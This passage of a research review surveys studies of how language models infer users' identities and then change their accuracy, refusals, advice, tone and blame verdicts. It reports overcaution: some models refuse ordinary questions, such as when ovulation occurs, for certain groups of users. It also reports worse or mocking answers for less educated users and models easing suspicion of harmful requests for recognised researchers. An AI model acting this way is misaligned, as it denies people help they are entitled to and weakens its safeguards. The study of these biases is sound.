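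These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and few real users mention six stereotyped interests in a row. Most of the stereotypes come from research on the United States, and a chatbot might make very different assumptions about a user in Lahore. The researchers found no stereotypes for non-binary people on these topics. The probes show only that a model's activations contain information about a group, and the model may not use that information when it writes an answer.

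### Real conversations

Later work casts doubt on whether probes trained on explicit statements can detect what a model infers in ordinary conversation. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes of this kind on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes had F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99 on new examples with explicit cues, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where they were scored against the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. Probes trained on natural conversations reached about 0.7. So the percentages from templated conversations may be a poor guide to what models infer in real ones.

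A model can also make a consistent guess that is wrong. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, guess users' demographics from 7,481 real conversations with people who had reported their own. It did better than always naming the largest group on only two of seven attributes: gender (an F1 score of 58.6%, against 49.8%) and English proficiency (70.4%, against 58.9%). It guessed "male", "18–34 years old" and "native speaker" too often. Probes on two smaller models beat simple strategies like this one in most cases, but their accuracy was still low.

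How much a model infers depends heavily on the cue. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, pay and the law. They signalled that a user was Black with a direct statement, a first name, African American Vernacular English, or an earlier chat written by a Black user. They also asked each model whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race. The table gives the share of these users whom each model identified as Black. The ranges for names cover three lists of names.

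| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier chat | under 2% | under 2% |

OLMo 2 7B identified 65.1% of the users who stated that they were Black, but labelled almost everyone else as white. When given no cue, Llama also usually answered "white", while GPT-5.2 answered "unknown". Holmov and colleagues found a similar default when they averaged the internal representations of users in their three models. The average user was male, European and middle-income, though the models were not very confident about any of these. This average probably reflects the conversations in the study's data as well as the models.

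A model's default assumption about the user matters because the absence of cues does not make the model neutral. If the son's message doesn't hint at where he lives, a model might answer as if he were European, and it might do the same for a user in Lahore whose message also lacks hints.

Tonneau and colleagues also compared the race a model inferred with the race the cue was meant to signal. Where the inferred race had a statistically significant effect on the answers, that effect was larger than the effect of the intended race. This fits the route through *b*, but the dialect results for OLMo do not. OLMo never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice. OLMo may have been responding to the wording itself, or asking a model about race may not reveal everything it has inferred.

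Different cues can therefore lead researchers to opposite conclusions. Tonneau and colleagues found this in eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice they tested. In those eight, the model appeared to favour Black users with at least one cue and white users with another, and the difference was too large to be plausibly due to chance. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six types of cue in seven models and also found that the choice of cue could change the findings about bias. Explicit statements had stronger effects than subtler cues, so a test that tells the model "the user is a woman" may exaggerate how differently it treats women who never mention their gender.

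A model can treat groups of users differently without inferring who belongs to them, because the groups tend to talk about different things. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues placed questions about pay, health, benefits, law and politics after real conversations and found that the topic of the conversation was generally the best predictor of the answer. For example, models recommended lower salaries after conversations about job hunting, which younger people were more likely to have. A model could therefore recommend lower salaries to younger users without having inferred their age. Topic explained only part of the demographic differences, which were small to begin with. Controlling for topic typically reduced the influence of demographic features by about 15%.

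Some cues identify an individual. Coding tools such as Claude Code give the model the user's email address, and models can recognise some authors by their writing style. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that some of the most capable models, including Claude Sonnet 5, behave differently when they infer that the user is a particular well-known AI researcher. For instance, they may be less suspicious of a potentially harmful request.

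### Changing what the model has inferred

If a model has made a wrong guess about a user, researchers can try to correct it by editing its activations, a technique known as steering. Neplenbroek and colleagues took the probe's weights for the group that the user had stated, multiplied them by a number *N* and added them to the activations at several layers:

$$h' = h + N w_k$$

This raises the probe's score for group *k*. The question is whether it also changes what the model writes.

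When users had stated their group, that group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations, even after a conversation full of conflicting stereotypes. For many groups, this was true in every conversation. The models also mentioned the stated group more often in their answers. If the edit was too strong (*N* was too large), the answer was only the name of the group.

Steering was much less successful when users had not stated their group. The researchers added the weights for "no information", hoping the models would stop making assumptions. This made the stereotyped group less likely on the surprisal measure for some attributes, but answers to indirect questions generally mentioned that group even more often. One possible reason is that the probe had learned "no information" from introductions that left out personal details. Adding those weights may not remove an inference the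 model later made from the user's hobbies.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tried to remove the effect of a cue instead. They gave five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, pairs of conversations that were identical except that one contained cues to race, gender or age and the other contained neutral filler. Each conversation ended with a request for five film recommendations. They then subtracted the activations in the neutral conversation from those in the conversation with cues, at the layers that most influenced the answer.

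The larger this internal difference was, the more the recommendations tended to change. For Asian cues in Llama, the correlation reached 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Cues suggesting the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations in all five models, but cues suggesting the user was white had no significant effect in any of them. This is consistent with models treating a white user as the default, though it could also mean that the cues for white users were weak.

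To remove a cue's influence, Yan, Wu and Le averaged the internal differences to find a direction *v* in the model's activations, scaled to length 1. They then subtracted the part of the activations that lay along it:

$$h' = h - \alpha (v \cdot h) v$$

Setting α to 1 removes that part completely, and larger values push the activations in the opposite direction. Setting α to 5 changed the recommendations of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B up to 9.2 times as much as an instruction to ignore demographics did. In Mistral-7B, the instruction sometimes slightly strengthened the cue's influence. Removing the direction had little effect on general ability, and accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 percentage points.

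It was harder to remove the influence of one attribute without affecting another. When conversations contained two types of cue, the edit significantly reduced stereotyped recommendations for the intended attribute in only 7 of 18 settings, and it did so without affecting the other attribute in 3 of those 7. In one setting with Qwen3-8B, for example, removing race also reduced recommendations associated with the user's age.

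Yan and colleagues used cues such as foods, hobbies and cultural references, so the internal difference could represent the subject matter as well as the user. In the notation of Jin, Heil and colleagues, it could be a mixture of *s* and *b*. Yan and colleagues do not claim that the models first infer an identity and then act on it.

Holmov and colleagues came closer to changing *b* itself. They gave one copy of a model a conversation and a second copy only a multiple-choice question about the user. They compressed the first copy's activations into 128 numbers, added those to the second copy's activations, and adjusted the compression until the second copy gave the same answers as the first. The 128 numbers were the second copy's only information about the user.

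The researchers could then edit the numbers, for example by moving them from the average for "male" towards the average for "female", without changing the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed 78% of the model's answers about the attribute, compared with 21% when they edited the full activations and 13% when they made a random edit of the same size. The edits could also affect other writing. In one illustration, editing the user's inferred gender changed the gender of a story's main character.

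This gives researchers much of the control that Jin, Heil and colleagues lacked in 2024, but it is an imprecise way to set *b*, because editing one attribute also changed an average of 37% of the answers about the others. If a researcher changed the son's inferred gender and the verdict on his mother changed, some of the effect might come from an accidental change to his inferred age or income.

### Inferring identity from a voice

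Speech gives a chatbot more information about the user than text does, but models do not always use the voice well. Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, tested five models that both take in and produce speech. They wrote passages in English, Spanish and Mandarin about stereotypically masculine, feminine or neutral subjects, without any words that revealed the speaker's gender. A male and a female synthetic voice each read every passage, and the researchers asked the models to identify the speaker's gender.

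The subject of the passage influenced all five models. Each step from masculine to neutral to feminine multiplied the odds of the answer "female" by 1.7 to 24, depending on the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio gave the wrong gender in 2% of cases when the subject matched the voice, 29% when it was neutral and 90% when the two conflicted. The low error rate for matching passages does not prove that it could recognise the voice, because the subject alone would have led it to the same answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 could usually tell the voices apart, since it was wrong only 3% of the time on neutral passages, but it was still wrong in 20% to 55% of conflicting cases, depending on the language.

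Models also differ in which features of a voice they can identify. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), three speech models identified a speaker's accent correctly 19.4% of the time, barely better than the 16.7% expected from guessing among six accents. They answered "Mainstream US English" 95% of the time. Their accuracy on gender ranged from 50%, no better than chance, to 98.3%.

A model may look fair because it cannot recognise which group a speaker belongs to. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, asked eight speech models to choose between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations of what a speaker had said. Voxtral recognised only 13.4% of elderly speakers as elderly and chose the stereotype for them 48.8% of the time, close to an even split. When told that the speaker was elderly, it chose the stereotype 75.7% of the time. But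 recognising a group does not always lead to stereotyping. MOSS-Audio recognised 96.3% of elderly speakers and chose the stereotype for them 60.4% of the time, rising to 78.7% when it was told their age group.

On average, stating the age group increased stereotyped choices by 20.1 percentage points for elderly speakers and 9.2 for young ones. Stating gender had a smaller effect, increasing them by 4.7 points for women and 3.4 for men. Results were similar when the researchers replaced the recordings with transcripts, so most of the stereotyping probably comes from the underlying language model rather than from how it processes speech.

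## Differences in the help and advice users receive

A model's impression of a user can lead it to get more facts wrong, refuse more requests, recommend different things, or use a different tone. The best-known experiments on accuracy, refusal and dialect date from 2024 and tested models that companies have since replaced. Most later studies have used other designs, so they can show whether the general problem remains but not whether a particular figure has changed.

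### Accuracy

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, using 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They asked each question with and without a short biography of the user before it. One invented user, Alexei, came from a small village in Russia, had little schooling, wrote broken English and liked fishing and old cars. Another was a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston.

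On TruthfulQA, all three models gave significantly fewer correct answers to less educated users and to non-native speakers of English. The science results were less uniform. To separate education from nationality, the researchers also wrote biographies with the same hobbies and very similar wording. Claude's accuracy for these users was as follows:

| User | TruthfulQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| No biography | 78.2% | 95.6% |
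| American, more educated | 76.5% | 94.1% |
| Iranian, more educated | 77.4% | 94.8% |
| American, less educated | 74.1% | 91.7% |
| Iranian, less educated | 66.2% | 69.3% |

Scores on each test were about 2.4 percentage points lower for the American user with little schooling than for the educated American. For the Iranian users, the gap was about 11 points on TruthfulQA and 25.5 on SciQ. Educated users' scores barely differed by nationality. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this comparison. Llama 3's science score was 88.7% without a biography, 66.0% for the less educated Iranian and 67.4% for the educated American, so most of its drop seems to come from having any biography in the prompt.

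Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography and 3.0% for less educated Americans. Some of these were questions it answered for other people, on topics including nuclear power, weapons, reproductive anatomy and the 9/11 attacks. For example, it would not tell one of these users when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, but answered correctly for everyone else. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less educated foreign users no more often than users without a biography.

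Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training with human feedback may be partly responsible. Raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, and a model may learn to stay silent when it might mislead someone. Some of the results also have a less worrying explanation. Asked about investing, Claude replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters," apparently taking the biography as a character to play. That is still a failure, but a real villager who asked the same question without such an introduction might not have received such an answer. The researchers acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures and may have exaggerated the effect.

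*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used more natural text than earlier work on fluency. The researchers started from about 174,000 real requests for writing help, produced 190,911 versions that varied in fluency, and compared the answers of 34 open-weight models. The models mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the requests, but not surface errors such as misspellings. The least fluent requests got substantially worse answers than the most fluent ones. The study did not test whether the answers were factually accurate, but it suggests that someone who asks for help with a letter because his English is weak will get a worse letter than a fluent writer would.

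### Refusal

Chatbots refuse some requests because of guardrails, the restrictions developers add to prevent harmful or contentious answers. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) examined whether these restrictions depend on the user. They sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Each conversation began with a user's biography, followed by a request that GPT-3.5 refused only some of the time, such as a question about how people cheat on tests. GPT-4o labelled the replies, counting a polite change of subject as a refusal.

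When users asked for restricted information, GPT-3.5 refused younger users more often than older ones, women more often than men, and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups. It also tended to refuse political requests that clashed with the user's stated politics.

GPT-3.5 even refused users at different rates depending on which American football team they supported. Los Angeles Chargers fans had the highest refusal rate for every type of request. GPT-3.5 refused them 5% more than Philadelphia Eagles fans on restricted information and 10% more on left-leaning political requests. This may be partly because the model used the team as a clue to the user's politics. The more conservative a team's real supporters were, the more GPT-3.5's pattern of refusals resembled its pattern for openly conservative users (correlation 0.42).

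The evidence on restricted information is weaker than it looks because each group had only five biographies, all written by GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues checked how much this mattered by comparing two sets of biographies for Black users and two for white users. Refusal rates for restricted information differed significantly between sets describing the same group, so some of the differences by age, gender and ethnicity could come from details in a few biographies. The researchers found no such problem with political requests.

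Later studies found large differences between models in how often they refused. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models took on a persona and labelled texts, for example by how offensive they were. They wrongly refused 14.7% of the time on average. With a Black persona, some models never refused and others refused 40% of the time. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models answer a survey about abortion stigma as 627 invented people. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused outright. Over three runs, it refused at least once for 8.1% of the white personas and 75% of those whose race was "Other". Models in both studies were imitating people, so the results may not apply to users who ask for advice.

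*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that a model could refuse one group far more often than another and still look fair on a bias test that leaves refusals out of the score. Kumar and colleagues' tests left them out. The paper's own evidence of uneven refusals comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model released in 2024. Part of that evidence is ambiguous, because sanctions, rather than prejudice, may lead a model to refuse a request that mentions North Korea. This evidence does not establish how often the leading chatbots of late 2026 refuse one group more than another.

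### Advice on pay

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) studied the advice language models give people negotiating a job offer. In their main experiment, they sent 80,000 queries to four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They changed only the candidate's first name and pronouns, keeping qualifications, experience and occupation the same. All four models set a higher salary target for men, but the size of the gap varied widely, averaging $1,594 for Llama and $15,915 for Claude.

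The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate could negotiate. The odds that they favoured remote or hybrid work were 2.3 times as high for women as for men, and the ratio for parental leave was similar. They encouraged men more than women to ask for company shares, relocation assistance and severance pay. In an earlier experiment with open-ended advice, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in answers to women, though there was nothing about children in the prompts. Born and colleagues had 500 American adults rate how strongly each of the 25 terms suggests a breadwinner or a caregiver. Most of the terms that the adults linked to caregiving were ones that the models recommended to women.

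Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about her preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the average is correct. They are responding to the defence that women may, on average, care more about flexible work, in which case the models' advice would suit more of them. They also cite research in which the gap in preferences narrowed once people saw how much long-term pay they would lose by choosing family-friendly terms. The defence is even weaker for the salary targets, since few people prefer to be paid less for the same job. At best, a lower target might be a realistic guess about what employers offer women, but the advice would then help to preserve the existing pay gap.

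Gaps are much smaller when gender is less obvious. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and people who had reported their demographics. They then compared the answers that Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave to different groups. The largest average difference in recommended salary was just over $400, and Llama recommended slightly more for women than for men. Both models recommended lower salaries for non-white users than for white users, and lower salaries for older people.

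These results are compatible with the larger gaps Born and colleagues found, because the two studies used different models and cues. A name with matching pronouns is a much clearer signal of gender than an unrelated conversation. Conversation topics may also account for some of what Kearney and colleagues found, as they did in Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues' later study of real conversations.

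A user's role in the negotiation can matter more than either gender gap. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) found that ChatGPT models recommended different salaries for the same job depending on whether the employee or the employer asked. The median difference ranged from $7,500 for a version of GPT-3.5 to $25,000 for a version of GPT-4.

### Advice on health and law

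In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) put four questions about quitting smoking to six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3. The users described themselves as 16, 21, 40 or 68 years old, and as novices, informed amateurs or experts. Software checked each answer for seven kinds of fact, such as nicotine replacement, withdrawal symptoms and prescription medicines.

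Every model named prescription medicines least often to 16-year-olds. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88% of its answers to 40-year-olds, and Claude Sonnet did so in 50% and 97%. In one answer, Claude told a teenager to talk to a trusted adult and named no medicine.

Telling teenagers about stop-smoking medicines less often is not clearly a bias, because American regulators have not approved these medicines for adolescents. According to official guidance, there is too little evidence to judge whether treatment helps that age group. Still, a chatbot can name a medicine and explain why doctors do not usually prescribe it to a 16-year-old. The study's software could not distinguish a recommendation from a warning, so the study shows only that teenagers were less likely to be told that the medicines exist.

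All six models were more likely to refer novices than experts to a doctor or another authority, and age does not explain this difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash referred them in 69% of its answers to novices and 26% of its answers to experts, although the medical guidance is the same for both.

Kearney and colleagues asked two models whether a user with a given symptom should seek medical attention. A doctor had confirmed that the right answer did not depend on the user's demographics. Both models generally recommended medical attention more often to non-white users than to white users, except for users of mixed ethnicity, and less often to older users. It is hard to say who is worse off, because an unnecessary visit wastes time and money, but missing a necessary one can be dangerous.

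Stating a person's identity outright can have a much larger effect. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 descriptions of the patient. The models recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for patients in other groups with the same clinical details. The models were making decisions about patients rather than advising users, but a patient who mentions his sexuality to a chatbot gives it the same information.

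The limited evidence on legal advice suggests that a user's identity affects the answers, but doesn't show that any one group consistently gets worse ones. Kearney and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about users' rights, such as whether an employee may refuse to let an employer track his phone, and recorded how often the answer favoured the user. Llama gave favourable answers more often to women and non-binary users than to men. Qwen gave them more often to Black users than to white users, and less often to users of mixed ethnicity. Across all the groups, those that got favourable answers more often from one model tended to get them less often from the other (a correlation of −0.52). Tonneau and colleagues, who also tested legal advice, found that even a single model could appear to favour different groups depending on which cue indicated the user's identity.

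The results for government benefits were more consistent. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they qualified, even though the question contained all the relevant facts and gender was not one of them.

### Overt and covert prejudice about dialect

A model may describe a group in flattering terms but still make negative judgements about people who talk like its members. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) distinguish overt prejudice, expressed in open statements about a named group, from covert prejudice, which appears in negative judgements made without any mention of the group. They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on African American English.

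Their method adapts an experiment from linguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers used tweets in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and versions of the same tweets in standard American English. They put each text *t* into a template *v*, such as "A person who says *t* tends to be", and measured

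$$p(x \mid v(t))$$

which is the probability that the model continues with the word *x*, for example "intelligent" or "lazy". If this probability changes when only the dialect changes, the model associates the trait with the dialect. The researchers also ran the test with unrelated tweets in each dialect, because people who speak differently often discuss different things, and the results were similar.

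When the prompt named African Americans, the words GPT-4 most strongly associated with them were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompt used African American English without mentioning race, the top words were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Psychologists have surveyed Americans' racial stereotypes several times since 1933. The stereotypes that models associated with the dialect were closest to those in the oldest results, and more negative than those found in any of the surveys.

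Dialect also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant had committed murder and the models had to choose between life imprisonment and death, they chose death for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

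Hofmann and colleagues found that common ways of improving models did not solve the problem. Larger models showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice. GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, had much more favourable overt stereotypes than its predecessor GPT-3, but its covert stereotypes were not significantly different. This is probably because developers and raters recognise and remove open racism, but few look for prejudice about grammar.

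The trial figures do not predict what a chatbot would do in court, since no court convicts people on the basis of one tweet. Most of the 12 versions were also not chatbots, and even the GPT-4 version dates from 2023. Tonneau and colleagues' more recent experiments show that dialect can still change advice, especially from OLMo 2 7B. But these experiments measured advice rather than stereotypes, so they do not show whether the covert associations have faded.

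### Wording and tone

Models can give two users the same facts but treat one of them worse. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the models' refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude 3 Opus's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users. Some of its other answers used similar language. Asked what a monkey would learn in a human household, Claude began, "I tink da monkey gonna learn ta interact wit da humans". This may be another case of the model playing the character in the biography, but a user would probably find it insulting either way.

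Advice can also be too hard to read. *Dr. Bias* (2025) compared medical advice for patients of different ethnicities using the Flesch reading ease score, which is based on the length of words and sentences. Ordinary prose scores between 0 and 100, and higher scores mean easier text. Mental health advice for American Indian and Alaska Native patients scored as low as −8.7. Advice for Indigenous patients also tended to be longer, which makes it even harder to use in a crisis.

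Less obvious features of a user's writing can affect the style of the answer. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two ways. One version had features that linguists have found to be more common in women's English, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "lovely" and "we". The other was more direct and used "I". Human readers judged that 95% of a sample of rewrites still asked for the same thing as the original.

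The four models in the study were GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, all of them old by August 2026. The wording associated with women generally led to plainer and less formal text, with shorter words. The effect was clearest for emails and job applications, while differences in answer length were less consistent. Requests with this wording were far more polite, but the answers were not.

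Van Koevering and Field considered whether the models were simply copying the user's style. They concluded that copying was not the whole explanation, because the style and complexity of the request explained at most 34% of the variation in any measure of the answer, and usually much less. Signing the request with a typically male or female name had virtually no effect on the answers, so a test that only swaps names would have missed the difference.

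It is less clear whether the difference harms anyone. A plain email is often better than a formal one, and the main measures did not assess whether the documents would succeed. "Let's compose an email together" is also a slightly different request from "Compose an email". In the paper's example, the reply to the collaborative request opens with a friendly offer of help, which the user would delete before sending. The stronger concern is job applications, where an employer may take a less formal letter as a sign of a weaker candidate.

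### When tailoring helps

Some of these differences might benefit users, because a good adviser doesn't say the same thing to everyone. Health advice is one area where more tailoring would help. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the chat histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, including 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of ChatGPT's answers. It then rated the answers in 5,657 of the conversations again, this time using a summary of what the user had revealed in earlier chats.

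When the judge was given more information about the user, it rated about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe as high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most. Fasting or lifting heavy weights may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a recent operation. The exact share is uncertain because the judge was a language model rather than a doctor, and a list of illnesses may have biased it toward high-risk ratings. The added information also lowered some ratings, but only for 6% to 10% of the conversations first rated high-risk.

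Details that users had disclosed, such as an illness or a medicine, made the difference. Age and gender were poor substitutes, since each was at most weakly associated with risk in most of the countries before the judge saw the summaries. This supports tailoring advice to what users say about their circumstances, but not guessing those circumstances from the group they seem to belong to.

Even information that users volunteer can lead to worse advice. In Yousefi and colleagues' study of smoking, five of the six models gave fewer facts to self-described experts than to novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an average of 4.2 of the seven kinds of fact to novices and 2.7 to experts. A 40-year-old lung specialist who had secretly smoked for years asked how to quit and got one of the shortest answers in the study. It contained two of the seven kinds of fact and dwelt on the shame that health workers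 feel about smoking.

The models may have assumed that experts already knew the basics. But a lung specialist who asks for advice can know that a medicine exists without ever having considered taking it. If a chatbot tells people less when they explain their background, they have a reason to hide it. The comparison is imperfect because the experts and novices also had different jobs and smoking histories. The pattern also did not hold for GPT-5.5, which gave experts slightly more facts. For the two Claude models, where the gap was largest, the lengths of the answers did not support the explanation that experts were getting the same content in fewer words.

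Yousefi and colleagues propose a "factual floor", a set of core facts that every user should receive when they are relevant, though the model can still adapt its tone and vocabulary. When they reran the questions with a short instruction to this effect, the gap between age groups in how often models named prescription medicines shrank by 25 to 62 percentage points. Excluding a question about pregnancy, five of the six models included more facts overall, and Claude Sonnet's average rose from 3.7 to 5.1.

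The number Grok 4.3 included fell from 6.1 to 5.5. Part of this drop was intended, because the instruction discouraged methods without good evidence and Grok stopped suggesting that people quit abruptly without aids. But Grok also less often mentioned the health risks of smoking, even though the instruction called for them.

A uniform floor can also be wrong. The instruction made an exception for pregnant users because American guidance does not recommend these medicines for them, and a spot-check found no answers that recommended the medicines to these users. It made no exception for teenagers, so chatbots mentioned the medicines to them about as often as to adults. Yousefi and colleagues conclude that the floor should vary with age, which means that a chatbot would sometimes have to ask the user's age.

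## How identity changes verdicts about blame and credibility

When people ask a chatbot to judge a dispute, the user's identity and the other person's can both affect the answer. If a mother asks whether she went too far, the verdict might depend on her own gender and on whether she upset a son or a daughter.

### Gender and blame

Sharma and colleagues tested both possibilities with their 11,270 Reddit posts, each rewritten in four versions to cover every combination of man and woman for the narrator and the other person. They kept only conflicts with one other person in which at least 70% of Reddit's votes had gone to the same verdict. They used four models to classify whether the narrator was at fault in each version: GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen-32B and a version of Qwen trained to reason like DeepSeek's R1 ("DeepSeek" below). A verdict that everyone was at fault also counted as blaming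 the narrator.

A flip favoured women if the model blamed a male narrator but excused a female one, or if it blamed the narrator only when the other person was a woman. The net effect is the share of comparisons that flipped in women's favour minus the share that flipped against them.

| Model | Verdicts that flipped | Flips that favoured women | Net effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
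| DeepSeek | 6.3% | 64% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | 4.8 |
| Llama | 5.2% | 73% | 2.4 |
| Qwen | 19.1% | 64% | 5.2 |

All four models favoured women, but most verdicts did not change, and between 27% and 36% of the flips went against women.

The other person's gender affected the models' verdicts more than the narrator's did. In one post, a man had refused to move near his partner's university because he doubted that the degree would justify the extra rent and debt. All four models excused him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend. Llama wrote that he had put his own finances ahead of her educational goals, although it had called the same decision reasonable when the partner was a man. GPT-5 mini blamed both partners, and DeepSeek still excused him.

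The next table separates the two roles and gives the odds ratios beside the net changes.

| Model | Female narrator: odds of blame | Female narrator: net fall in blame (points) | Other person female: odds of blame | Other person female: net rise in blame (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | × 0.74 | 0.9 | × 3.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | × 0.65 | 1.6 | × 9.2 | 8.1 |
| Llama | × 0.48 | 1.0 | × 8.1 | 3.8 |
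| Qwen | × 0.91 | 1.1 | × 2.7 | 9.4 |

Female narrators had 9% to 52% lower odds of blame than male narrators, while having a woman as the other person in the conflict multiplied the narrator's odds of blame by 2.7 to 9.2. The larger odds ratios make the changes in verdicts look bigger than they were. GPT-5 mini blamed 14% of male narrators in conflict with a man and 23% of those in conflict with a woman, which is only about a 1.8-fold increase in the odds. The ratio of 9.2 comes from a regression that compares versions of the same post. The model was almost certain about most posts, and multiplying very small odds by nine usually leaves the verdict unchanged. Qwen had the smallest odds ratio for the other person's gender but the largest net effect, because more of its verdicts were borderline.

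In the 6,855 non-romantic posts, swapping genders did not also change the type of couple. A female counter-party still made blame more likely in every model, but the odds ratios were only about 2.1 to 4.2. The narrator's gender still had a significant effect in three of the four models. Some of the overall effect may therefore depend on how models treat different types of couple, but not all of it.

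Sharma and colleagues had the models rate the other person on a scale from 1 to 10 to see what else changed with the verdict. The models rated women about half a point more sympathetic than men who had behaved identically, and also more reasonable, more harmed and less responsible for the conflict. In most models, verdicts were more likely to flip when sympathy and reasonableness ratings rose more. This is only a correlation, because the models gave the ratings separately from the verdicts. If the same tendency applies to the son's question, the models would judge his mother more gently than they would judge his father for the same phone call.

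The other person's gender had a weaker effect in family conflicts than in others, and a stronger effect in conflicts about relationships and communication. The effect hardly depended on culture, at least as far as a prompt can represent culture. The researchers told three of the models to answer as people from 19 countries, including Norway and Pakistan, and making the other person female increased blame in every case. The effect was not clearly smaller for countries with more gender equality.

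These results don't show which verdicts were wrong. The models were generally lenient, and Llama blamed only 8% of narrators. Reddit's voters had blamed the narrator in 44% of the posts where Llama became harsher because the other person was a woman, compared with 17% of the posts where its verdict never changed. In many of these cases, the harsher verdict may have been the better one, and the mistake may have been excusing the narrator when the other person was a man, although Reddit's voters may have had the same bias.

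Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, found a similar pattern in longer answers from ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They wrote 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator describes their own bad behaviour and asks if it was reasonable. In one, the narrator keeps bees with a partner and has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else. In scenarios about couples, the models put the whole blame on men more often than on women, by an average of 23 percentage points. GPT-5.4 did so for 90% of men and 68% of women. The answers to women also contained more empathy and less instruction.

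These scenarios swapped a man with a girlfriend for a woman with a boyfriend, so the gap could come from harshness towards men, protectiveness towards women, or both. A second set, about disputes in public or at work, changed only the narrator's gender, and the gap in full blame was 6 points. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that the other person's gender matters more than the narrator's, although the two sets also described different kinds of misconduct. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored all the answers, was one of the models that judged men more harshly. If it also scored the same sentence as more punitive when addressed to a man, the true gaps would be smaller than those measured.

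Asking a model about its principles may not reveal this kind of bias. Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, asked GPT-4 whether a bomb disposal expert could use violence against an innocent person to prevent a nuclear explosion. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), its answers averaged 6.4 when Amanda would attack Adam and 1.75 when Andrew would attack Anna. But when asked to rank acts such as harassment, abuse and torture by how wrong they were, GPT-4 did not distinguish between male and female victims. GPT-4 is an old model and the dilemma is far-fetched, but the more recent studies suggest that the asymmetry has not disappeared.

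### Judging a text by its author's nationality

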